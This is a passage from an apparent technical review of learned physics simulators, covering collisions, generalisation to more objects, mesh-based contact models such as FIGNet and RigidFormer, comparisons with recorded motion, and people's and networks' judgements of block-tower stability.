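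Chang and colleagues ran three networks for 50 steps, about five seconds, and the predictions of all three drifted from the true paths. The Neural Physics Engine's predictions stayed close at first and diverged slowly. With six to eight balls, those of the other two diverged wildly towards the end. Comparing the networks is most useful early in the run, before all the predictions are wrong.

One control is to run the hand-coded simulator twice, from starting states that differ by a tiny amount, and note when the two runs diverge. A learned simulator with one-step errors of about that size can't be expected to follow the true path for much longer. The control matters most when the number of objects changes. More balls in a box collide more often, so errors grow faster, and the error after five seconds would rise even if the learned simulator's rules were equally accurate for any number of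 balls.

### Rare collisions

The share of steps predicted correctly would be a useless score for the bouncing-ball scenes of Battaglia and colleagues. Collisions are so rare in these scenes that a model that had never learned about them would still predict a ball's motion exactly on more than 99% of steps.

Squared error helps because it gives large mistakes more weight. The constant-velocity guess makes no error in free motion, so its whole average of 0.074 comes from collisions. Collisions occur in less than 1% of the steps, so the average error on those steps is more than 7.4. The interaction network's 0.0020 is harder to interpret because it might come entirely from collisions, or partly from small errors in straight-line motion that would build up in a rollout. Separate scores for free motion and collisions would show how much error comes from each.

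Rare events are a problem in training too, because a network can get a low average error by learning only the common case. *Grounded in Contact* (2026) describes a model of robot actions whose training data mostly show an object that stays still. To stop the model from always predicting that the object won't move, the researchers drew only 20% of the training examples from cases where it stays still.

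The largest test so far shows how much the timing of collisions matters. In the 270-object scenes of Ouyang and colleagues, the position error after 120 steps was between 1.7 and 2.9 cm, depending on the scene. They report a larger error, 11 cm, after 100 frames of scenes with up to 10 objects, like those in the training data. Most of the collisions in the large scenes come later, so the smaller early error doesn't show that 270 objects are easier to predict. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also report the error after 360 steps, which was between 71 and 84 cm. They had no simulator trained on 270 objects for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this later error comes from the jump in number and how much from chaos.

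### More objects or more crowding?

Adding objects usually changes other properties of the scene. Battaglia and colleagues sampled the side lengths of their boxes from the same range, 1 to 3 m, whatever the number of balls, so six balls cover on average about 20% of an average-sized box and nine cover about 31%. Nine balls of average size also don't fit in the smallest boxes, so the nine-ball scenes must include fewer small boxes or fewer large balls.

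Their twelve bodies also start in the same region of space as their six. There are 66 pairs instead of 15, so about 4.4 times as many pairs will be very close together at the start. Gravity is strongest and changes fastest at short distances, which may be why even the network trained on twelve bodies had a fairly large error. A longer string, by contrast, isn't more crowded. Each mass still has at most two springs, and doubling the length raised the error by only about 12% over that of a network trained on the longer string. The string is therefore the cleanest test of changing only the number of objects, though also the easiest.

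To separate the effect of the number of balls from that of crowding, a researcher could test the simulator on nine balls in a box with 1.5 times the area, which keeps the crowding the same, and on six balls in a box with two-thirds of the area, which changes only the crowding. If the error rises in the second test but not the first, the problem is crowding. Large demonstrations rarely allow this comparison. *RigidFormer* (2026), for instance, reports that its scenes of up to 216 cubes differ in more than the number of cubes.

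Adding more objects may also not make the task any harder. *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026) surveys robots that learn to move objects. In the test of one method it lists, the robot never had to move the extra cubes.

The number of interactions may matter more than the number of objects. In *Object-centric Denoising Diffusion Models for Physical Reasoning* (2025), a model trained on 25 kinds of two-dimensional puzzle made larger errors when more interactions took place. It also had trouble applying what it had learned from one kind of puzzle to another. The researchers suspect that the model processes the positions of all the objects at once and ties a collision to the layout in which it occurred. Chang and colleagues designed their neighbourhood mask to prevent this.

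### A controlled test from 2026

In *GPWM*, Ren, Bronars and colleagues (2026) varied the number of objects separately from their shapes and materials. They trained several simulators on one to four falling objects and tested them on five to seven. Their own model, GPWM, represents objects as clouds of particles and predicts their motion by starting from random motion and refining it step by step. They compared it with PhysCtrl, which generates motion the same way, and with the graph network of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues. The figures are average position errors in millimetres over the whole rollout, for shapes in the training data.

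| Simulator | 1–4 objects | 5–7 objects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 96.8 | 100.9 | 1.04 |
| PhysCtrl | 48.5 | 122.7 | 2.53 |
| GPWM | 37.5 | 45.1 | 1.20 |

PhysCtrl had half the graph network's error on familiar numbers of objects (one to four) but a larger error on new ones (five to seven). Testing only the familiar numbers would therefore have misled anyone who needs to simulate seven objects. The ratio of error on new numbers to error on familiar ones can also mislead. The graph network's error rose least, but it was still more than twice GPWM's on five to seven objects. A simulator that is poor everywhere may get only slightly worse when the scene changes, so a reader needs both the ratio and the error itself.

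When the shapes were new as well, GPWM's error was almost the same, at 45.2 mm. GPWM has no neighbourhood mask, and at a coarse level it relates every part of the scene to every other. A network can therefore handle a modest increase in the number of objects without the specific structure of the 2016 models. For this test, Ren and colleagues don't report scores for a constant-velocity baseline or for a model trained on five to seven objects, so part of the 20% rise in error may come from harder scenes.

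Other recent tests are harder to compare. *EqCollide* (2025) presents results on three soft objects as a test of generalisation from two, but every network in the comparison first had further training on 200 three-object examples, so the results measure how well a network adapts. *NEXUS* (2026) tests scenes of two, three and five objects and measures the error at the end of the rollout, while Ren and colleagues average it over all the frames. If an error grows with the square of time, its average is a third of its final value, so figures from the two papers can't be compared directly.

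### What people expect

Both 2016 papers suggest that their rollouts look right to people even after the rollouts diverge from the true paths. Battaglia and colleagues write that such rollouts "do not violate people's expectations", and Chang and colleagues make a similar but more cautious remark. Neither group tested this with participants. The researchers watched the videos themselves, knowing what the network was supposed to do.

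People's expectations about many moving objects may also be too vague for an event to violate them. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) reports nine experiments with 313 people, who watched moving objects and then continued the motion in their minds. With one object, their estimates agreed with the true motion. With two, a model that simulates one object at a time fitted their answers better than a model that simulates both together. Strong cues that the objects belonged together eased this limit but didn't remove it.

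If people can imagine only one moving ball at a time, they may accept a wrong rollout of nine balls because they can't check it. And few people have any experience of twelve bodies orbiting one another. A plausible-looking rollout would then be weak evidence that the network predicts as people do.

A better test would compare people's errors with the network's when both predict where particular balls will go in scenes of three, six and nine balls. It should vary the number of balls people have to follow separately from the crowding. People who simulate one ball at a time should do worse as they follow more balls, even in a larger box with no more collisions per ball. An interaction network or Neural Physics Engine calculates each ball's motion separately with the same rules, so its error per ball should stay about the same. The network could then pass every test of generalisation to new numbers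 of balls and still not generalise as people do.

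## Handling complicated shapes and checking against measured motion

The networks of 2016 predicted the motion of balls and point masses, and a ball's shape is fully described by its radius. A teapot or a gear can touch its neighbours anywhere on its surface, and the point of contact affects how it spins. Learned simulators can now handle such shapes, but most of their published accuracy figures measure how well they imitate a hand-coded simulator. Only a few research groups have compared them with recordings of real objects.

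### Why contact between real shapes is hard to learn

Suppose a ball is falling at 2 m/s, or 2 mm per one-millisecond time step, and bounces with a restitution of 0.5. If the gap below it is 2.1 mm, it is still falling at about 2 m/s when the step ends, but if the gap is 1.9 mm, it hits the floor and ends the step moving up at 1 m/s. A difference of 0.2 mm in position changes the next velocity by 3 m/s, whereas gravity changes it by only 0.01 m/s per step. Training tends to produce a more gradual function, so the simulated ball may slow down before it reaches the floor, or sink into the floor before it bounces.

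When a 10 cm cube lands almost flat, a tilt of a tenth of a degree raises one edge by less than 0.2 mm, but it determines which edge hits first and so which way the cube starts to turn. Allen, Rubanova and colleagues point out in *Learning Rigid Dynamics with Face Interaction Graph Networks* (2022) that fine surface details also strongly affect the outcome.

A simulator also has to detect when objects touch. Programs usually store a shape as a mesh, a surface of flat triangles that meet at points called nodes. Many graph networks detect collisions by linking nodes of different objects that are close together. If a corner of one cube strikes the middle of another cube's face, and that face is 1 m wide with nodes only at its corners, the nearest of those nodes is 0.71 m from the point of impact. A network that links nodes up to 0.1 m apart would not link the cubes, so it would predict that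 one passes into the other. Such misses would be common because two cubes almost never meet corner to corner, as Allen and colleagues note.

### From particles to faces

One remedy is to fill each object with particles, so that some particle is always near the contact. Mrowca, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Flexible Neural Representation for Physics Prediction*, and arranged the particles in a hierarchy that links the parts of an object at several levels of detail. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues also used particles. The amount of computation rises steeply with detail, since halving the spacing puts eight times as many particles in the same volume and creates up to 64 times as many pairs to check.

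MeshGraphNets, a 2021 design, uses the nodes of the mesh, which are usually far fewer. It misses collisions on large faces unless the user extends the distance over which it links nodes, and then it may have to process thousands of links.

Allen and colleagues, at DeepMind, linked triangles instead of nodes. Their network, FIGNet, predicts a step as follows:

1. A search finds every pair of triangles on different objects that lie within a set distance of each other, normally 0.1 m.
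2. For each pair, the program finds the closest point on each triangle. It describes the contact by the gap between these points, the positions of the triangles' corners relative to them, and the directions in which the triangles face.
3. A small shared network turns this description into three effects, one for each corner of the receiving triangle.
4. Each node adds up the effects from contacts and from neighbouring nodes on its own object. After ten rounds of this exchange, the network predicts the node's acceleration.
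5. The program moves the nodes, finds the rotation and shift that best fit their new positions, and applies these to the original mesh, so the object keeps its shape.

This is the interaction network's calculation with triangles as the senders and receivers. In the cube example, the closest point on the struck face is in the middle of that face, so a reach of 0.1 m is enough.

FIGNet also has an extra node at the centre of each object, linked to all the object's other nodes. Without this node, the effect of a blow to one end of a finely divided mesh might need more than ten rounds to reach the far end, so the far end would not respond in that step. When Allen and colleagues removed the node, errors hardly changed for simple shapes but rose sharply for complicated ones.

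Allen and colleagues tested FIGNet on MOVi, a set of scenes simulated with the Bullet engine in which 3 to 10 objects are tossed onto a floor. MOVi-A contains cubes, cylinders and spheres, and MOVi-B has 11 kinds of object, including teapots, gears and knots. The table gives position errors after 50 steps for FIGNet and for their own versions of the older designs.

| Where the network detects contact | Contact links, MOVi-A | Error, MOVi-A | Error, MOVi-B |
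|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 2,515 | 0.180 m | 0.368 m |
| Mesh nodes, short reach | 4 | 0.705 m | 0.538 m |
| Mesh nodes, long reach | 10,637 | 0.119 m | 0.460 m |
| Mesh faces (FIGNet) | 233 | 0.115 m | 0.127 m |

With simple shapes, long-reach nodes are about as accurate as faces but need 46 times as many links. With complicated shapes, faces are more accurate. Allen and colleagues describe the advantage as about fourfold. That is right for mesh nodes, but the advantage over particles is closer to threefold. Even when trained only on MOVi-A, FIGNet had a lower position error on MOVi-B than any of the older designs trained on MOVi-B itself, which is strong evidence that it can handle new shapes. It is not always faster, though, taking 0.34 seconds per step of MOVi-B on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.15 to 0.22 seconds for the others.

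### One token per object

HopNet (Wei and Fink, 2025) also works on meshes. According to *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), it connects the nodes on each object's surface in a way that reflects Newton's laws. It is accurate but slow. *RigidFormer* (May 2026), which takes a different approach, estimates that preparing HopNet's data structures for MOVi-B takes about 15 days.

RigidFormer relies on the fact that a rigid object moves as a whole. Six numbers describe the object's movement in a step, three for the shift and three for the rotation, even if its surface has a thousand nodes. RigidFormer therefore calculates interactions between objects instead of between nodes or triangles. It needs only points on each surface, not the triangles that join them.

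For every surface point, the program lists 12 numbers: the direction and distance to the nearest point on another object or the floor, the point's velocity, its displacement since the start, and the object's mass, friction and restitution. An encoder condenses all the points of an object into one list of 768 numbers, called a token. A Transformer, the kind of network used in language models, then updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. It has no neighbourhood mask to limit this exchange to nearby objects, so it has to learn which objects matter.

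A token summarises the whole object, but the result of a collision depends on exactly where the surfaces meet. RigidFormer handles this with four anchor points, spread far apart on each object. For each anchor, it combines the information in the tokens with details of the surface nearby, giving closer points more weight, and predicts an acceleration *a*. The anchor's next position is

*q*(next) = *a* × Δ*t*² + 2 × *q*(now) − *q*(previous)

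If *a* is zero, the anchor keeps its velocity, so the network does not have to learn that objects keep moving. The program then finds the rotation and shift that best map the four anchors onto their predicted positions, and applies them to the whole object.

This last operation matters because the four predictions rarely agree perfectly. If each step stretched the distance between two anchors by 1%, the object would be 2.7 times as long after 100 steps. The alignment removes this stretching at every step, but the network still has to learn to keep objects from overlapping. Using more than four anchors did not improve position accuracy. In a separate set of trials on MOVi-B, the error after 100 frames was 0.198 m with three anchors, 0.161 m with four and 0.208 m with eight.

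### How accurately RigidFormer imitates the simulator

On MOVi-B, RigidFormer's average error after 100 frames was 0.108 m in position and 12.65 degrees in orientation. HopNet's errors were 0.176 m and 17.91 degrees, and those of a re-implementation of FIGNet were 0.516 m and 24.96 degrees. At 240 frames per second, 100 frames last about 0.4 seconds, and gravity moves a freely falling object about 0.85 m in that time. RigidFormer's position error is about an eighth of that distance, which is good, but the error could still grow a lot in a longer rollout.

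The network can also predict ten frames at once, which lowers the position error at 100 frames to 0.071 m. Its designers attribute this to the smaller number of chained predictions. That is probably part of the reason, but the longer steps also leave less motion to predict. Every rollout begins from four true frames, which are frames 0 to 3 with single steps and frames 0, 10, 20 and 30 with steps of ten. With steps of ten, the network therefore has to predict only the last 70 frames instead of the last 97.

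The strongest test of new shapes used 120 scenes from MOVi-C, with 518 different scanned household objects. About 40% of the objects in these scenes were larger than any in the training data, and all were lighter. Without further training, the version of RigidFormer trained on MOVi-B had a position error of 0.086 m after 50 frames, compared with 0.105 m for HopNet. RigidFormer's position error was also lower when both networks had trained on simpler shapes, but HopNet predicted orientation better when both had trained only on spheres (an error of 6.56 degrees, compared with 7.55).

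RigidFormer is still more accurate than HopNet on the scanned objects, but its error there was 2.9 times its error on familiar MOVi-B shapes, compared with 2.2 times for HopNet. Harder scenes may account for part of both increases. Training on varied shapes also helped less than one might expect. The version trained only on spheres had an error of 0.096 m, 12% above that of the version trained on MOVi-B. Fifty frames last a fifth of a second, so many objects may have had few collisions by then.

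RigidFormer tested large scenes by firing a ball at 30 m/s into stacks of cubes. After 50 frames, the average position error was 1.21 m with 64 cubes, 0.69 m with 125 and 0.13 m with 216. The ball had the same size and speed each time, so its energy was shared among more than three times as many cubes in the largest stack as in the smallest, and many of them probably barely moved. The falling error is therefore not evidence that the network gets better as objects are added. RigidFormer calls these scenes stress tests and "not a controlled ablation of the object count". The network had also trained on stacks of all three sizes, and there were only two test scenes for each size. The results show that the network can run scenes this large without breaking down, but they are not evidence that it generalises to new numbers of objects.

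### Why imitation can't show an improvement

All the MOVi errors are distances from Bullet's output. Bullet therefore has an error of zero on this measure, and a network can at best match it.

Suppose a real ball rebounds at 1.0 m/s and the simulator predicts 1.2 m/s. If networks are scored against the simulator, one that also predicts 1.2 m/s gets a perfect score, while one that predicts 1.0 m/s appears to be wrong by 0.2 m/s. Scoring them against a recording of the real ball reverses the ranking. Without the recording, nobody can tell whether a difference between a network and its simulator is a mistake or an improvement.

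A network trained only on one simulator's output also has no information about the real ball, so any improvement on the simulator would be luck. To do better reliably, it needs recordings of the ball's motion, either as training data or as a guide for adjusting its inputs.

### Fitting a hand-coded simulator to recordings

For a fair comparison, the researcher must first fit the hand-coded simulator's physical parameters to recorded motion, which is called system identification. The researcher starts the simulator from the first recorded state, measures how far the simulated motion departs from the recording, changes the parameters and tries again. A search program usually does this hundreds of times. The final test should use recordings held back from the fitting.

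For a sliding block, the fit needs only one line. A block that starts at 1 m/s and stops after 25 cm has a coefficient of friction of

*μ* = *v*²/(2*gd*) = 1/(2 × 9.81 × 0.25) ≈ 0.20

If the cameras overestimate the starting speed by 5%, the fitted friction becomes 0.22. The simulator then reproduces the recorded stopping distance from the recorded speed, although both that speed and the fitted friction are wrong. Fitted values can compensate for errors in the measurements as well as in the simulator's contact model.

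The most widely used recordings show a 10 cm acrylic cube tossed onto a wooden surface. Three cameras tracked the cube at 148 frames per second, and 570 of the 750 tosses were good enough to keep (*ContactNets*, 2020). Acosta and colleagues fitted friction, stiffness and damping in three engines to 550 of these tosses. The average position and rotation errors over a toss were 1.4 cm and 16.5 degrees for Drake, 1.5 cm and 16.5 degrees for Bullet, and 2.5 cm and 21.7 degrees for MuJoCo. They measured these errors on the same tosses they used for fitting, but this probably matters little because each engine had only three adjustable parameters.

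These are good results for such a violent motion. The rotation errors varied widely because in some tosses the real cube bounced and settled on one face, while the simulated cube slid and stayed on another. All three engines did badly on certain tosses, often those where an edge or corner struck the table while sliding.

Recordings can determine a parameter only if it affects the recorded motion. The cube slid a great deal, so a wrong friction coefficient clearly increased the error. Acosta and colleagues also fitted Drake and MuJoCo to recordings of a two-legged robot landing from a jump. The robot's feet did not slip, so many different friction values fitted about equally well, and those recordings would not help predict how the robot moves on ice.

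### Learned simulators on real pushes and collisions

Allen and colleagues trained FIGNet directly on recordings of a robot pushing objects across a surface. The full collection covers 11 objects and four surfaces, but they used only constant-speed pushes on one surface. They tested half-second predictions on 1,000 recordings. To fit MuJoCo and Bullet, they ran 500 trials of an automatic search on 50 recordings, after finding that more recordings did not help. Trained on 128 recordings, FIGNet had a lower typical error than both engines in both position and rotation.

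As with the acrylic cube, the best friction values depended on the engine. For the floor, they were 0 in MuJoCo and 1.106 in Bullet. These values can't be compared directly, because MuJoCo uses the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients while Bullet multiplies them.

Part of FIGNet's advantage could come from learning to allow for errors in the recordings. In some of them, the object appears to move before the robot touches it, or the robot's tip appears to be inside the object. An engine that receives the recorded positions uses them as if they were correct. To check whether this explained the whole advantage, Allen and colleagues compared FIGNet with a formula developed specifically for pushing, which they supplied with accurate information about each push. FIGNet did better than the formula too, and they conclude that it also models friction more accurately, especially the friction that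 resists turning.

This is good evidence that a learned simulator can be more accurate than hand-coded ones on real motion, but the task was narrow. The test pushes involved the same objects and surface as the training pushes, and only one object moved at a time. FIGNet would need new recordings for a new surface, whereas an engineer might only have to refit the friction in MuJoCo.

Far fewer recordings can be enough if a hand-coded simulator generates the training data. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator*, pushed one 3D-printed cube into another and fitted MuJoCo's contact settings to just three recordings of about 20 frames each. On 14 new recordings, the fit reduced MuJoCo's average error from 1.14 to 0.73, on a scale that combines position and angle. They then trained a FIGNet-type network on 3,000 collisions simulated with the fitted MuJoCo.

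On the real test recordings, the network was about as accurate as the fitted MuJoCo simulator, with a slightly lower position error. With 14 recordings of the same two cubes, such a small difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The comparison with a second network, which Huang and colleagues trained on 3,000 rotated copies of the three real recordings, is more informative. That network had higher errors than the first. Rotated copies contain no new kinds of collision, while the fitted simulator could produce many.

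The network's main advantage over MuJoCo in this study is that it is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in the input would change the outcome. Huang and colleagues used this to find, in at most ten rounds of search, how fast to push one cube so that the other would stop on a target. They acknowledge that their method depends heavily on how well the fitted simulator matches the real contacts. They also had the network predict a cube hitting a group of ten others, but compared this prediction only with MuJoCo's.

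### Mixed designs

A simulator can also be partly hand-coded and partly learned. In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) kept the hand-coded contact detection and trained a network to calculate the resulting motion. Many earlier networks for robots received only the robot's state and commands, so they had to memorise the floor and obstacles of their training scenes. This one receives the contact points, so it can handle a new floor. Each robot needs its own network. Xu and colleagues trained each one on 100,000 simulated trajectories and could then adjust it with real recordings.

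Son, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PaletteSim*, published in November 2026, divided the work differently. PaletteSim first calculates free motion, the movement that gravity, existing velocity and the robot's motors would cause if nothing were in the way. It uses hand-written equations for this. A graph network then corrects the positions of a few points on each object to account for contacts and joint limits:

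corrected position = free-motion position + Δ*t* × *r*

Here *r* is the network's output, in metres per second. Suppose free motion would put a corner of a box 3 mm below the floor after a 20-millisecond step. An upward correction of 0.15 m/s raises the corner by 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003 m, back to floor level. For a box in mid-air, the network only has to predict zero. The program then fits the box's position and orientation to the corrected points.

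Son and colleagues trained the network on the output of four engines, MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. An extra input, the engine latent, specifies which engine's contacts to imitate. It consists of two coordinates on a plane, with one quarter of the plane for each engine. After training, a point near a border between quarters can produce contact behaviour between that of two engines. To match a real recording, a search program adjusts the latent along with physical parameters such as mass and friction, while the network stays fixed.

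Son and colleagues fitted these inputs to 400 of the recorded cube tosses and tested the result on 85 others. After fitting, PaletteSim had a lower error than MJWarp (a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors), PhysX and two learned simulators. It also came closest to recordings of a walking humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. For the robot, they fitted the first 1.6 seconds of 40 clips and predicted the next half-second of the same clips. This is an easier test than predicting new walks, because each prediction continues a motion used to set the parameters.

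Being able to choose a point between engines explains only part of this success. A fitted latent reduced the error score by 8.1% on the tosses and 20.4% on walking, compared with the best of four fixed settings, one for each engine. The scores use squared errors, so the typical error fell by roughly 4% and 11%. These percentages compare versions of PaletteSim with one another, not with the hand-coded engines.

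PaletteSim learned its contact rules only from simulators, yet it matched real motion better than the hand-coded engines in the comparison. This is possible because recordings of real motion guided the choice among many contact behaviours. It can't reproduce effects that all four engines leave out, such as bending.

To find out how much the hand-written part contributes, Son and colleagues trained a version without it. This version received the velocities, gravity and any robot commands directly, but had to learn how to use them. On simulated MOVi-A scenes, its average error over 1.2 seconds was 70.14 cm, compared with 31.07 cm for the full version. On MOVi-B, its error was 48.15 cm, compared with 32.60 cm. Even a 2% error in gravity puts a falling object 2.5 cm out of place after half a second, so it hits the floor at the wrong time.

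The hand-written equations are not enough on their own. Replacing the graph network with a Transformer raised the error on MOVi-A just as much, to 70.77 cm, even though free motion was still available. RigidFormer, which is also a Transformer, had an error of 37.32 cm in the same comparison, so the result is evidence against that particular replacement, not against Transformers in general. On MOVi-B, PaletteSim had almost the same error as SDF-Sim, an earlier learned simulator that scored 32.67 cm.

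### Speed

Learned simulators differ greatly in speed. On one graphics processor, a single step of a MOVi-B scene took RigidFormer 12 milliseconds, FIGNet 336 and HopNet 4,229. At 240 steps per simulated second, RigidFormer takes almost three seconds to simulate one second of motion. If each step covers ten frames instead of one, it takes about 0.3 seconds. These timings don't include a hand-coded engine, so they don't show whether RigidFormer is faster than Bullet.

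Son and colleagues compared PaletteSim's speed with that of hand-coded engines. With 1,024 robot scenes running in parallel, PaletteSim completed about 38,100 intervals of 20 milliseconds per second, 1.60 times as many as MJWarp and 3.22 times as many as PhysX. This is 762 seconds of simulated time per second across all the scenes, or about three-quarters of real time for each one. The hand-coded RaiSim was faster with small batches, so PaletteSim's speed advantage depends on running many scenes at once, as engineers do when they train a robot by trial and error.

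PaletteSim is fast partly because its network covers four short time steps in one pass. A hand-coded engine can also save time by taking longer steps, but this makes it less reliable. When Son and colleagues increased the engines' steps to 20 milliseconds, 69.9% of MJWarp's rollouts and 50.2% of PhysX's stayed within reasonable bounds, compared with 95.7% of PaletteSim's.

### Choosing a simulator

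An engineer with accurate meshes and good estimates of the masses and friction should normally start with a hand-coded simulator. It needs no training data, and a few recordings may be enough to improve its settings, as the two-cube study showed. The recordings should include the kinds of contact that matter for the job, such as sliding.

If the shapes come from a camera, someone must turn the images into complete meshes before a hand-coded engine can use them. RigidFormer can work from the points that a single depth camera records. When it received only the visible side of each object, after further training on such data, its error on MOVi-B at 100 frames rose from 0.108 to 0.136 m. Adding a second network to fill in the hidden side reduced the error to 0.120 m. RigidFormer still needed each object's mass, friction and restitution, and in this test it also received the true positions and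 orientations for the first four frames.

A fully learned simulator makes most sense when there are at least a hundred or so recordings of the same objects doing the same kind of thing, and a fitted engine still makes errors that matter. Factory robots that push the same few parts all day would suit it. If the parts or the surface change often, the gain in accuracy may not justify making new recordings.

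Mixed designs suit jobs in which free motion is well understood but contact is not, as in most work with rigid objects. They also suit jobs that need millions of rollouts. Setting one up from scratch takes far more effort than fitting an existing engine. Son and colleagues, for example, used 251,000 simulated trajectories to train the version that covers all their robots and objects.

Without recordings of the real objects, an engineer cannot tell which simulator is closest to them. The engineer can instead train the robot to cope with a range of possible contacts. Son and colleagues trained one walking controller in PaletteSim while randomly varying the engine latent, and another in MJWarp with the same variation in the physical parameters. On the real robot, the PaletteSim controller strayed 25.9% less from the commanded path.

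## Testing networks that see only images of block towers

Pixel-based models allow a fairer comparison with people than simulators that receive exact states. In 2016, research teams at Facebook and MIT separately tested whether such networks and people could predict if a block tower would fall.

### PhysNet

In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus of Facebook used a video-game engine to simulate 180,000 towers of two, three or four blocks, half of which fell. They varied the camera position, lighting and background at random, and set aside 12,288 towers for testing.

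Their main network, PhysNet, learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it trained on towers. From a single picture, it predicts in one pass whether the tower will fall and where each block will appear one, two and four seconds later.

For a test on real objects, the researchers also filmed 493 towers of painted wooden cubes. They held a pole against the top block and then quickly pulled it away, even when the tower was stable, so that the pole did not reveal whether the tower would fall.

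| Network | Right on simulated towers | Right on real towers |
|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GoogLeNet, pretrained on photographs | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| GoogLeNet, not pretrained | 86.5% | 59.2% |
| Simple classifier using pretrained GoogLeNet's features | 65.8% | 62.5% |

PhysNet's lead over the simple classifier was 23 percentage points on simulated towers but only 4 on photographs of real ones, where each score is uncertain by about 2 points. Pretraining raised GoogLeNet's score on real towers by ten points but made no difference on simulated ones, so testing only on simulated towers would have missed this benefit.

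Ten people did the same task after practising on 50 towers with feedback. PhysNet did better than the best of them on simulated towers and about as well as people on real ones. It could also judge towers of a height missing from its training data, though less accurately. A version trained without four-block towers judged 77.3% of them correctly, compared with 84.7% for the version trained on all three heights. Leaving out three-block towers reduced accuracy on them less, from 87.9% to 84.5%, perhaps because the training data still included both shorter and taller towers.

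These were strong results for 2016. That year, Li, Azimi and colleagues also trained a network to predict directly from an image whether a tower would fall (*To Fall Or Not To Fall*, 2016). *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) welcomes PhysNet but points out that it needed at least 100,000 scenes to learn one judgement about a narrow range of towers. Lerer and colleagues accept that such networks need far more examples than a simulation does, because they have to learn physics from scratch.

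PhysNet matched people's accuracy on real towers, but its mistakes tended to be different. It usually erred by predicting that a tower would stand when it fell, which Lerer and colleagues attributed to physical differences between the real and simulated blocks. People usually make the opposite mistake, predicting that a stable tower will fall.

### How the MIT researchers set up their comparison

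Zhang and colleagues tested people, networks and a version of the IPE on the same towers. Each of the 1,000 test towers had four cubes, 1 m wide. The researchers placed each cube at random around the centre of the one below, with a standard deviation of 0.29 m, so that about half the towers would fall. A tower falls if, at any joint, the centre of mass of all the cubes above lies beyond the edge of the cube underneath.

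This IPE also works from images. A vision program uses three pictures of the tower, from viewpoints 45 degrees apart, and searches for arrangements of blocks that would produce them. The rest of the model works much as in the 2013 experiments, with 20 noisy two-second simulations per tower. The random push is a horizontal force applied to the bottom block during the first second, and its direction keeps changing. The tower counts as unstable if the top block's height has changed by more than 0.2 m by the end of the simulation.

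Without noise, the IPE judged 94.2% of the towers correctly. Zhang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of position noise and push, and chose a position error of 0.1 m with a push of strength 40 because these settings made the model's accuracy and answers resemble people's.

They tested LeNet, a small network from 1998 for reading handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a larger one from 2012 for recognising objects in photographs. They trained both on 200,000 labelled pictures of four-block towers, along with a version of AlexNet that had already been trained on ImageNet. Each network takes one picture and returns a confidence score for each of the two answers.

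The researchers divided the towers into groups of ten, added four obvious cases to each group and collected 80 sets of answers per group from online workers. They used only the answers of workers who got all four obvious cases right, which excluded people who weren't paying attention or couldn't recognise a plainly stable tower.

### Stable towers that people expect to fall

| | Right on stable towers | Right on unstable towers | Right overall |
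|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0% | 92.9% | 65.5% |
| IPE | 40.7% | 99.0% | 70.3% |
| LeNet, 200,000 images | 91.3% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 200,000 images | 94.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| LeNet, 1,000 images | 68.0% | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Pretrained AlexNet, 1,000 images | 72.5% | 74.2% | 73.4% |

People expected about 77% of the towers to fall, although only half did. The IPE predicted a fall for about 79%, because noise makes a stable tower look unstable more often than the reverse. The fully trained LeNet predicted a fall for about 49%.

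Zhang and colleagues tested whether the networks lack this bias only because they make so few errors. They trained new networks on between 100 and 20,000 images, using five different training sets of each size. Networks trained on about 1,000 images were roughly as accurate as people, but their errors were still spread evenly between stable and unstable towers. The answers of the LeNet trained on this few images did correlate better with people's than those of the fully trained LeNet.

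Another experiment used only stable towers and varied how precarious they looked. In the safest-looking set of 100 towers, the centre of mass of the blocks above one joint was 0.1 m from the middle of the block below. In the most precarious-looking set, the distance was 0.4 m, close to the 0.5 m at which the tower would fall. The researchers chose camera positions that showed the offsets clearly.

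People and the IPE consistently predicted that the most deceptive towers would fall, and both did better when the offset was smaller. The networks' scores barely changed between sets, and LeNet classified 93% of the most deceptive towers correctly. A network that labelled every tower "stable" would get a perfect score on this test, so the researchers also tested AlexNet on unstable towers that looked stable. It classified more than 93% of those correctly.

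### Whether the bias shows that people simulate

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people have a mental model of how the world works and that these networks lack one. The IPE's overall accuracy is poor evidence for this, because they chose its noise partly to match people's accuracy. How its errors are split between the two kinds of tower is better evidence, because they did not choose the noise to match that split. Overall accuracy does not determine the split, since a model that is right 70% of the time could judge 70% of each kind correctly, as LeNet nearly did after 1,000 images.

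The best amount of noise also seems to vary between studies. In the 2013 tower experiments, the best position error was a fifth of a block's shorter side. Zhang and colleagues used half that because, with the push they chose, the larger error would have made their IPE right only 52.1% of the time. Errors by the vision program may explain part of the difference.

The bias could also come from caution rather than noise. People may see the blocks accurately but hesitate to call a risky tower stable, since trusting a tower that falls is usually worse than avoiding one that stands. A network could imitate this caution without simulating anything. LeNet and AlexNet trained on equal numbers of stable and unstable towers, so their training didn't favour either answer. If the researchers had counted "stable" only when a network's confidence was at least 90%, more of its errors would have been on stable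 towers. But this would reproduce people's trouble with precarious towers only if the network's confidence was lower for them, and its steady accuracy doesn't suggest that it was.

*Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (Bahr, Zetzsche and Maldonado, 2025) describes earlier evidence for such a safety margin. Samuel and Kerzel found that people's bias shrank after they heard the physical rule for stability. Errors in locating an object's centre of mass didn't explain the remaining bias, so noise in perceived positions is unlikely to account for all of it.

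A margin of constant width doesn't fit all the results either. Bahr and colleagues showed 33 people 300 stacks of two cubes, each from three viewpoints. If people used such a margin, they would accept a stack whenever the upper cube's centre was inside a smaller square on the lower cube. For most participants, the accepted area was instead a square turned by 45 degrees, which left out the corners.

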